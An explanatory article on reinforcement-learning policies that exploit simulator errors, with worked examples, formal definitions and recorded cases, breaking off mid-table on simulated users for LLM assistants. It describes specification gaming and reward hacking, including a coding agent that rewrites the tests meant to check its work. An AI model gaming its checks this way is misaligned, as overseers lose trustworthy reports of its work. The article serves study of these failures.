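# Policies that exploit flaws in their simulator, and how reinforcement learning can be restricted to policies that do not

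## What does it mean for a policy to exploit its simulator?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Much of this learning takes place in a simulator, a computer model of the setting where people intend to use the program. A learned behaviour exploits the simulator when it earns a high reward by relying on something that is true only in the simulator, and does worse in real use than another behaviour that the simulator ranked lower.

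Most examples come from robotics, where researchers train in simulators because a simulator can run thousands of robots at once and faster than real time, and a fall breaks nothing. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) credits this kind of training with drone controllers that outperformed human racing champions. It also holds that no simulator is perfect, and that a policy can do very well in one merely by exploiting its modelling errors.

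The failure has several names, including "reality gap", though that term covers any difference between a simulator and the world. "Model exploitation" is the usual term when the simulator is learned from data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, dates that phrase to work from 2018 and 2019, though researchers used the verb in this sense as early as 1996. "Exploit" doesn't imply intent here, because training only adjusts the policy to increase its reward, and using an error in the simulator is sometimes the easiest way to do that.

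### States, actions and return

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the choices available in that state. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Each step yields a reward, a number that expresses the task. A policy, which is what training changes, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

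The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Both the policy and the dynamics can involve chance, so reinforcement learning aims to maximise the expected return, J(π), which is the average of G over many episodes with policy π.

J depends on the dynamics as well as on the policy, so one policy can have different expected returns in two environments. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) isolates this effect by considering two environments with the same states, actions, reward function and starting conditions but different dynamics. The source domain is the simulator, where practice is easy, and the target domain is the deployment environment, where performance matters. The policy's expected returns in the two are J_sim and J_dep. Ordinary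 training in a simulator maximises J_sim, and its designers hope that this also raises J_dep.

The simulator and the real world share a reward function, which distinguishes this problem from reward hacking, where the reward itself fails to express what the designer wanted. This setup is a simplification. Da and colleagues point out that a simulator often provides complete, noise-free observations and carries out actions instantly, while real sensors miss things and real motors lag. Some such differences can still be treated as part of the dynamics, as Eysenbach and colleagues do with the rule that ends an episode.

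### Three routes to a goal

For example, a traveller must choose one of three routes to a goal. The traveller makes only one decision, so discounting doesn't matter.

The road always returns 8, in both the simulator and deployment. The bridge returns 10 if it holds and 0 if it collapses, and it holds with probability 0.9 in the simulator but only 0.1 in deployment. On the gravel path, the traveller always slides to one side, to the left with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.1 in deployment. Both sides lead to the goal and return 8.5.

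| Route | Outcomes | Simulator probabilities | Deployment probabilities | J_sim | J_dep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | arrives (8) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Bridge | holds (10), collapses (0) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Gravel | slides left (8.5), slides right (8.5) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Suppose training starts from a policy that picks each route a third of the time. Its expected return is 8.5 in the simulator and about 5.8 in deployment. In the simulator the bridge does better than this average and the road does worse, so a learning algorithm shifts probability towards the bridge. For any mixture of routes, J_sim is the weighted average of 8, 9 and 8.5, which is highest when all the weight is on the bridge, so training ends with a policy that always crosses it. Over the course of training, the simulator score rises steadily from 8.5 to 9, while the expected return in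 deployment drops from about 5.8 to 1. The gravel, the best route in deployment, would have returned 8.5.

An inaccuracy in the simulator does harm only if it changes which policy ranks first. The bridge beats the gravel in the simulator once its simulated chance of holding exceeds 0.85, because 10 × 0.85 = 8.5. If the simulator put the chance at 0.84 when the bridge really holds one time in ten, it would be badly wrong, but training would still choose the gravel. If the true chance were 0.84 and the simulated one 0.86, the error would be tiny, but training would choose the bridge and lose 0.1 in expected reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a paper from Google Research, describes reinforcement learning as bound to find and exploit even the smallest inaccuracies. That is fair as a warning about strong optimisers, but too strong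 if taken literally.

### How far apart are the two environments?

Much of the later theory relies on measuring how much the simulator's dynamics differ from those of deployment. Two measures recur, and both compare probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. With finitely many outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

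TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For the bridge this is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Tulsiani (2025), in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*, interprets the distance through a guessing game in which an observer sees one crossing and must say which environment it came from. The observer does best by answering "simulator" when the bridge holds, which happens in 90% of simulator crossings and 10% of deployment crossings. The difference between these two rates is the total variation distance.

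TV(P, Q) limits how much expected returns under P and Q can differ. Tulsiani proves that if a quantity always lies between 0 and B, its averages under P and Q differ by at most B × TV(P, Q). For the bridge, the limit is 10 × 0.8 = 8, which equals the actual difference, 9 − 1. For the gravel, the limit is 8.5 × 0.8 = 6.8, but the actual difference is zero.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome is under P than under Q:

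KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. For the bridge, with the simulator as P and deployment as Q, the calculation runs

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats.

The gravel has the same probabilities, so its divergence is also 1.76 nats, while the road's is zero. If a policy takes the bridge only some of the time, its divergence is proportionally smaller, so taking the bridge half the time gives 0.88 nats.

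Unlike total variation, KL divergence generally depends on the order of its arguments. The order makes no difference in the example because the two environments swap 0.9 and 0.1. But if the simulated bridge never collapsed, KL(simulator ‖ deployment) would be ln 10, about 2.3 nats, while KL(deployment ‖ simulator) would be infinite, because a collapse would be possible in deployment but have probability zero in the simulator. The collapse would then lie outside the simulator's support, the set of outcomes with positive probability.

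By Pinsker's inequality, KL(P ‖ Q) in nats is at least 2 × TV(P, Q)². For the bridge, this means 1.76 ≥ 1.28. Keeping the KL divergence small therefore keeps the total variation small, and with it the possible gap in returns. The limit obtained through KL is less precise, at about 9.4 for the bridge, where total variation gave exactly 8.

### Exploitation, harmless mismatch and plain failure

By either measure the bridge and the gravel are equally badly simulated, yet only the bridge causes trouble. What separates them is the ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two sets of dynamics as exploitable, for a given task and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

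J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_dep(π′) > J_dep(π).

Bridge and road are such a pair, since the bridge returns 9 and the road 8 in the simulator, but the bridge returns 1 and the road 8 in deployment. Bridge and gravel are also such a pair. Gravel and road are not, because gravel's return is half a point higher in both environments. Without the bridge, there are no reversals, even among policies that mix gravel and road, because each mixture has the same expected return in both environments. The definition is relative to a set of policies, so restricting that set is a possible remedy.

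The definition concerns how the simulator ranks policies and ignores the size of its errors. Suppose every route has a 3-point toll in deployment that the simulator omits. The omission would make every simulator score 3 points too high, but it would never lead training to a worse route. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute difference between J_sim and J_dep for a given policy the "performance gap". A performance gap can be a symptom of exploitation but does not establish it on its own. A reversal in the ranking is also harmless if it involves only policies that training would never settle on, but in the three-route example training settles on the wrong route.

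The gravel path is a harmless mismatch. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formalize this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Planning algorithms evaluate a state by adding the immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state, which is called a Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent for chosen policies and value functions if they yield the same Bellman updates. On the gravel, the calculation is 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 8.5 in the simulator and 0.1 × 8.5 + 0.9 × 8.5 in deployment. Both equal 8.5, so the simulator is as good as a perfect one for this purpose.

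That verdict depends on the task. If the left side were worth 10 and the right side nothing, the gravel would present the same problem as the bridge, even with the dynamics unchanged. Grimm and colleagues show that the class of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. A mismatch that is harmless for one reward function may therefore be harmful for another. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy of the world is not achievable, and is not necessary if the policy is robust to the remaining differences.

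Policies also fail in deployment when they meet situations that training did not cover, even if no artefact is involved. For example, a policy might take a wrong turn and earn little reward on a journey that starts from a village it never saw in training. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this a distribution gap and separates it from a dynamics gap, in which the simulator computes the wrong consequences. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on grasping with robot hands, likewise lists unfamiliar objects separately from faulty contact physics.

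One can often tell the cases apart by recreating the same situation in the simulator. The lost traveller does badly there too, and can improve by practising from the new village. The bridge policy does very well there, and more practice would not help because the policy is already optimal in the simulator.

The line is harder to draw with learned simulators. A network fitted to recorded data is least reliable where data are scarce, and if a policy trains only inside the network, no real experience corrects the errors. *RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation as a policy finding transitions that the learned dynamics misestimate and collecting returns that do not carry over to the real environment. The policy may have visited these states thousands of times in simulation, even though the data used to fit the simulator contain few or no examples of them.

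### Kinds of artefact

An artefact is any feature of the simulator's dynamics, observations or termination rules that deployment does not share, and it need not be a bug. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of an archer who practises outdoors, in a wind that usually blows from left to right, for a competition indoors. The best outdoor shot aims slightly left. Indoors that shot is worse than shooting straight, although the outdoor range simulates nothing incorrectly. It is simply a different place. More typical artefacts come from what a simulator leaves out or approximates:

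- Missing obstacles: in a grid world that Eysenbach and colleagues built, the simulator lacks a barrier that exists in deployment, so ordinary training produces a policy that heads straight for the goal and fails.
- Contact physics: to save computation, simulators reduce touching surfaces to points and simplify friction, which according to Aljalbout and colleagues can produce spurious forces and unstable grasps.
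- Numerical errors: a simulator advances in discrete time steps, and the small error of each step can add up over a long task.
- Termination rules: if practice episodes run on after a fall and deployment episodes stop there, as with a simulated humanoid that Eysenbach and colleagues trained, a policy can learn to rely on falls that cost nothing in practice.
- Errors of learned simulators: in the 10,000 rows of recorded walking that Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined, the four-legged robot never falls, so a network fitted to that recording has no example of a fall to learn from.

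## Is the fault in the reward, the simulator or the policy?

A traveller who always crosses the bridge is doing what training rewarded. Some researchers would say that the designer specified the task badly, and others that the task was fine but the traveller practised on the wrong bridge. The description matters mainly because it affects what people try to fix.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer wanted. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Accurate physics would not have prevented this, because flipping a real block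 also raises its bottom face.

The article also counts exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming. In one example, a simulated robot that was meant to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues define "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so they consider the task misspecified because the designer made a wrong assumption about the simulated physics. They expect similar mistakes outside simulators. For example, the designer of a system that optimises real traffic might implicitly assume that the routing software has no security holes.

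The bridge counts as specification gaming under this definition, because the designer specified the task with a reward and a simulator, and the simulator was wrong.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, takes a similar position. It uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms that cover both flawed rewards and flawed environments. It accepts that the objective may be accurate when the environment is at fault, and calls the boundary between the two kinds of flaw fuzzy. In one anecdote, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, where the game's own, fairly competent AI took over the fighting. Dharna and colleagues list the case under flawed environments because the researchers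 changed the boundary rules. They would have listed it under flawed rewards if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover.

A label that depends on the repair doesn't help much in finding the cause. The bridge also allows two repairs. The designer could correct the bridge's simulated chance of holding from 0.9 to 0.1, or cut the reward for a successful crossing from 10 points to 9.4. With the lower reward, the bridge's expected return in the simulator would be 0.9 × 9.4 = 8.46, just below the gravel's 8.5, and training would choose the gravel. But the original reward was correct, and lowering it helps only while the simulator is wrong. If engineers rebuilt the real bridge so that it held nine times in ten, it would be the best route, but a traveller trained with the lower reward would still take the gravel.

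### A correct reward in the wrong environment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classifies accidents by where the design process went wrong. It puts reward hacking under wrong objectives, which lead to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. It puts distributional shift, where the situations in use differ from those in training, under correct objectives. Here the system would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, but it learned from too little data or the wrong data. One example is a cleaning robot that uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor.

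The bridge is a case of distributional shift, because a traveller with the same rewards who knew the real odds would take the gravel. A common assumption in this field is that the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Amodei and colleagues consider that assumption very strong and impossible to test. It is false for the bridge, because the same action in the same state leads to different outcomes in the simulator and in reality.

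The same paper mentions, in its chapter on reward hacking, that agents exploit bugs in their environments, such as glitches that win video games. This is consistent, despite appearances, because an agent trained to play a video game usually goes on to play the same game with the same glitch, so the environment has not shifted since training. If the designers dislike the result, the reward did not specify what they wanted.

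*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) offers a cleaner test. It introduces small environments resembling chessboards, each with a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. A failure is a robustness problem, such as distributional shift, if the two functions are identical, and a specification problem, such as reward gaming, if they differ. In the three-route example, the designer values each outcome as the traveller does, so the bridge is a robustness problem.

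Four of the eight people who wrote that paper, including Krakovna and Leike, also co-wrote the 2020 article, so the two views don't come from opposing groups. The broad definition is useful for collecting everything that can go wrong in setting up a training task. When a policy is trained in one environment and used in another, the 2017 test is more informative because it shows whether the reward needs rewriting.

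Researchers still use the terms for these faults loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists specification gaming and even goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related" terms for reward hacking. Its category of environment-level exploitation covers cases such as a coding agent that rewrites the tests meant to check its work. This works in the real environment, so it doesn't depend on a simulator with the wrong dynamics.

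### Two rewards, or two sets of dynamics

The formal definitions keep the two problems apart. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, fix one environment and compare two reward functions, R and R′. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the robot's reward and the owner's form a hackable pair. Cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the robot's reward, but lower under the owner's. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders, even though the robot's reward omits the kitchen.

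*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitable dynamics in the same form, but it fixes the reward and compares two sets of dynamics. The bridge and road satisfy this definition. In both definitions, the ranking of two policies reverses.

Both definitions are symmetric, which Skalse and colleagues admit is counter-intuitive, since people care about only one of the two rewards. In the example of the three routes, a traveller who trains in the simulator takes the bridge, and in deployment loses 7.5 points compared with the gravel. If the two environments swapped roles, the traveller would learn to take the gravel and lose only half a point compared with the bridge. Bridge and gravel count as a reversed pair in both cases, despite the difference in loss. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking, because training may never come across the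 relevant policies. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change, however badly its reward would rank that.

### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

The definitions of simulator exploitation and reward hacking are so alike that the first may just be a form of the second. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves one direction, that simulator exploitation can always be expressed as reward hacking. Whenever the ranking of two policies reverses between two sets of dynamics, there is a second reward function that reverses their ranking inside the simulator alone.

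The proof relies on visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s during an episode, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of reward times visit count:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Let π be the policy that the simulator ranks higher and π′ the one that does better in deployment. The second reward is the difference between their visit counts in the simulator:

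R′ = F(π′) − F(π)

In the example, π is the policy of taking the bridge and π′ is the policy of taking the road. We treat each outcome as a state in which the traveller collects the reward, and we ignore discounting.

| Event in the simulator | Visit count, road | Visit count, bridge | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the road | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses the bridge | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Arrives by road | 1 | 0 | 1 |
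| Bridge holds | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Bridge collapses | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Under R′, the road returns 1 + 1 = 2 in the simulator, and the bridge returns −1 − 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −1.82. The original reward ranks them in the opposite order, with 9 for the bridge and 8 for the road, so the two rewards are hackable.

This works for any reversed pair. Under R′, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is 3.82 here. The sum is always positive because at least one visit count must differ. If they were all identical, the two policies would have had the same return under the original reward.

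So we can always treat an exploited simulator as a reward problem by finding a second reward, but that reward need not resemble what the designer wanted. In the table, R′ gives a bridge that holds nine times the penalty of one that collapses. R′ also ranks the gravel path below the road, although the gravel path is the best route in deployment. The path returns 0 under R′ because none of the events in the table happens on it. The construction guarantees the order of only one pair of policies.

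It also leaves out how the real bridge behaves. The proof uses deployment only to establish which of the two policies should win. If the real bridge held half the time, its return would be 5, still below the road's 8, and R′ would be the same. In this example, a more faithful second reward would pay 10/9 instead of 10 when the bridge holds. The bridge's expected return in the simulator would then be 1, as in deployment, and the other routes would stay at 8 and 8.5. But the designer would have to know the real odds to write that reward, and could then correct the simulator instead.

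The converse does not hold. The paper's counterexample has two actions, which we can picture as pressing one of two buttons. One reward gives a point for each press of the first button, and the other gives a point for each press of the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that always presses the first button has a return of 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. A policy that always presses the second button has the opposite returns, so the rewards are hackable. But no error in the dynamics could reverse the order of these two policies under a single reward, because their returns depend only on which button they press, not on what happens afterwards.

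Rewards and dynamics also differ mathematically. Expected return is linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the return. It is not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one probability can alter how often the policy reaches every later state. Rewards can also take any value, while probabilities can't be negative and must sum to 1. Results about reward hacking therefore don't automatically carry over to simulator exploitation, and the paper needs separate proofs to show when exploitation is unavoidable.

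### When the policy learns the wrong goal

A policy can also fail even when its reward is correct and its simulator accurately predicts the consequences of every action. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal.

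*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that this can be viewed as exploitation too, with the training levels serving as a faulty model of the later ones. That view has some merit, but it blurs a useful distinction. In CoinRun, running to the end and running to the coin earned the same reward during training, so at least one of the best policies in training would also have done well later. The agent happened to learn another, and a better learning algorithm might have found the coin-seeking policy. In the example with three routes, crossing the bridge is the only optimal policy in the simulator, so a better algorithm would only have found it faster.

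*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism. Two versions of a network can do equally well on the training data but differently afterwards, and which one emerges depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance. In one of the paper's examples, an agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In testing, episodes lasted 200 steps, and the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. This case is closer to CoinRun than to the bridge, because a policy of collecting shields only while monsters were around would also have done well in the short episodes. One could still put some blame on the simulator, since episode length is one of its properties.

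The remedy depends on where the fault lies. For the bridge, correcting the dynamics solves the problem completely. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. More accurate physics would not have had that effect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related point about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. If the agent's learned reward is biased, a better model of the dynamics can make matters worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

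Both groups of researchers contrast goal misgeneralisation with capability failures, in which the policy no longer does anything sensible. Shah and colleagues tested an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed competently and repeatedly collected penalties, whereas random behaviour would usually have scored 0 or 1.

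Simulator exploitation does not fit neatly on either side of that contrast. Its cause is a mistake about dynamics, which Langosco and colleagues associate with capability. But the traveller on the bridge isn't stuck or confused, and has an expected return of 1, compared with about 5.8 for a traveller who picks routes at random.

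## What cases have been recorded, and how was exploitation recognised?

Researchers would have to run at least two policies in both environments and find that their ranking reverses to establish exploitation under the formal definition. Few published cases include that test. More often, someone saw something impossible in a simulation and fixed the bug without testing the policy anywhere else.

### Evolved creatures

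The oldest cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep those that score best on a "fitness function". Like reinforcement learning, they search for whatever scores highest in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the field.

Several recorded cases come from the work of Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in the 1990s. His simulator used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step. That worked for ordinary movement, but errors built up when body parts moved fast. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In the jumping experiments, creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered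 a collision bug that threw them into the air. After Sims patched the bugs, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that were physically realistic.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift across the ground. The simulator's accuracy depended on the robot's body, so the search could find bodies that made the simulation less accurate.

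In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Their high scores were the only sign that something was wrong. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The evolved software applied forces so large that the number overflowed the memory reserved for it and came out as zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

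Nobody built the swimmers or landed an aircraft with those brakes, so these cases have no deployment score. We can still safely conclude from physics that they would fail, since a swimmer cannot gain free energy from real water by twitching.

Lehman and colleagues distinguish simulator bugs from flawed fitness functions. When Sims rewarded simulated creatures for average ground speed, the creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over. A real tower would fall over too, so the fault was in the reward rather than the simulator.

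Training on real hardware does not rule out artefacts either. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a circuit from physical components, scoring it for a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. The best circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to be stable for the two milliseconds over which the researchers sampled the output. The score was flawed because the sampling time was too short to detect the fluctuation. The circuit also depended on the computers in that laboratory, and might have had no signals to amplify in another building.

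### A game inside a neural network

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports scores from both a learned simulator and the actual game. The game is a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train the simulator, called a world model, to predict what follows each action, including whether the player dies. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside the world model.

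In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting during some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. No movement has this effect in the actual game. The controller also received the network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's memory. They believe this made it easier to find movements that manipulate the network's predictions.

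They then varied the temperature, which controls how random each prediction is. They trained a controller at each temperature and averaged its score over 100 rounds of the actual game.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the limit in the world model, but in the actual game they scored about the same as random play, which scores 210. Their scores were slightly lower, but the difference is small compared with the variation between games. The controller trained at temperature 1.15 lasted longer in the actual game than in its world model, which the added randomness had made harder than the game.

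The fireball trick is a clearer case of exploitation than the low-temperature failures, because the world model rewarded a specific behaviour that is useless in the game. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the world model did not shoot, no matter what the player did. Almost any policy would have scored close to 2,100, so training did not select for good ones. Similarly, the training levels in CoinRun did not distinguish running to the coin from running to the end.

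The table shows that simulated scores were a misleading guide to choosing a temperature, although it can't directly show a reversed ranking because each row comes from a different version of the simulator. The simulated score was highest at 0.10, and Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the actual game. That check was quick for them, but it takes much longer for robot policies trained in video world models, because somebody has to run a robot.

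### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did run a robot in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, which studied Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used for a 2019 navigation competition. The robot must drive to a point given by its coordinates, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of that point. A second score, SPL (success weighted by path length), also depends on the route, ranging from 0 for a failure to 1 for a success by the shortest possible route.

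A simulated robot in Habitat slides along a wall when it hits one. Many simulators and game engines work this way because it makes control smoother for human players, but the real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Agents trained in Habitat learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them. A flaw in the SPL score increased the benefit of sliding. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall.

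Kadian and colleagues trained nine agents, each for 500 million steps. Each agent used a depth camera, a colour camera, or depth estimated from colour images. For each kind of visual input, the researchers trained one agent with sliding and two without it, and the two without sliding had different amounts of random error in their movements. The researchers set up a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and made a 3D scan of each for the simulator. Every agent made the same five journeys three times in each arrangement, both in the simulator and on the robot. The 405 robot runs took about 40 hours.

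To compare the two sets of results, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between each agent's simulated score s and its real score r, where s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents:

correlation = Σ(s − s̄)(r − r̄) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(r − r̄)²)

The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. For success rates it was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. For SPL the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order on the robot and in the simulator.

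Two agents that used estimated depth formed such a pair. The one trained with sliding had an SPL of 0.80 in the simulator and 0.58 on the robot, while one of those trained without sliding had 0.75 in the simulator and 0.66 on the robot. The agent that scored higher in the simulator therefore did worse in reality, which is the reversal that the definition requires. Sliding may not be the only cause, since only the second agent had practised with random movement errors.

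Kadian and colleagues then retuned the simulator in which they tested the agents. They tried 22 settings, combining sliding on or off with eleven levels of movement error. The simulator matched reality best with sliding off and no movement error.

| Measure | Original simulator | Retuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Reversed pairs by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

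In the retuned simulator, the two estimated-depth agents scored 0.44 and 0.58, which put them in the right order. The agents had not changed, so none of them drove the robot any better than before. The retuning gave researchers a better way to choose between existing policies, one that took under a minute instead of 40 hours.

On the robot, the three agents trained with sliding had the same average SPL, 0.61, as the three trained without sliding and with the larger movement errors, although according to the paper, policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. Among the agents with colour cameras, the one trained with sliding did best. It is easier to see that the agents trained with sliding depended on it in a separate simulated test in scanned buildings, which were furnished and more cluttered than the laboratory. When the researchers switched sliding off in that test,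 the average SPL of these agents fell from 0.61 to 0.34, while the average of the others fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

### How much a correlation can tell

A low correlation suggests that a higher score in the simulator is little reason to expect better performance in reality. Exploitation can cause a low correlation, but so can blurred camera images or chance. Chance matters especially when most simulated scores are nearly equal, as the success rates were here, because small random differences then determine the correlation.

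The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only nine agents. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. The second interval is too optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same agents and rooms from which they calculated the correlation.

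A high correlation between J_sim and J_dep doesn't rule out exploitation, because the correlation depends on which policies the researchers test. In the example of the three routes, it is about −0.83. If researchers tested only the road, the gravel and mixtures of the two, it would be exactly 1. They might conclude that the simulator was excellent, but training in it would still produce the policy that takes the bridge.

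The robot benchmark *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation between simulated and real success rates of 0.96 on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 on all tasks. These are good results for a simulator used as a test, but the policy had learned from real demonstrations and no simulated data, so it had no chance to adapt to the simulator's errors. A policy can also behave differently in simulation and in reality while succeeding at similar rates. This one put a spoon into a bowl in 80% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones, but it did so in different ways.

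*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which is about robot policies that take images and verbal instructions, points out that Pearson correlation does not directly measure whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. Spearman correlation does this better because it uses only the order of the scores. Mean maximum rank violation also accounts for how much each ranking error matters. For each policy, it finds the largest real performance gap to any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps. In the three-route example, the gaps are 7 for the road, 7.5 for the bridge and 7.5 for the gravel. Their average is about 7.3, close to the 7.5 points that the traveller actually loses. But this measure, too, can only find reversals among policies that somebody has tested.

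### Language models and simulated users

For an assistant that talks with people, the user is part of the environment, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's replies as the environment's dynamics. Developers often train assistants with a second language model that plays the user. These simulated users tend to write predictable, cooperative and well-organised messages, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

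Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model, further trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. The reward always came from the same two language models, which judged the conversations. Afterwards, 283 people each compared two assistants while working on a piece of writing.

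| Assistant | Judges' score with the role-playing user | Judges' score with the user trained on real messages | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
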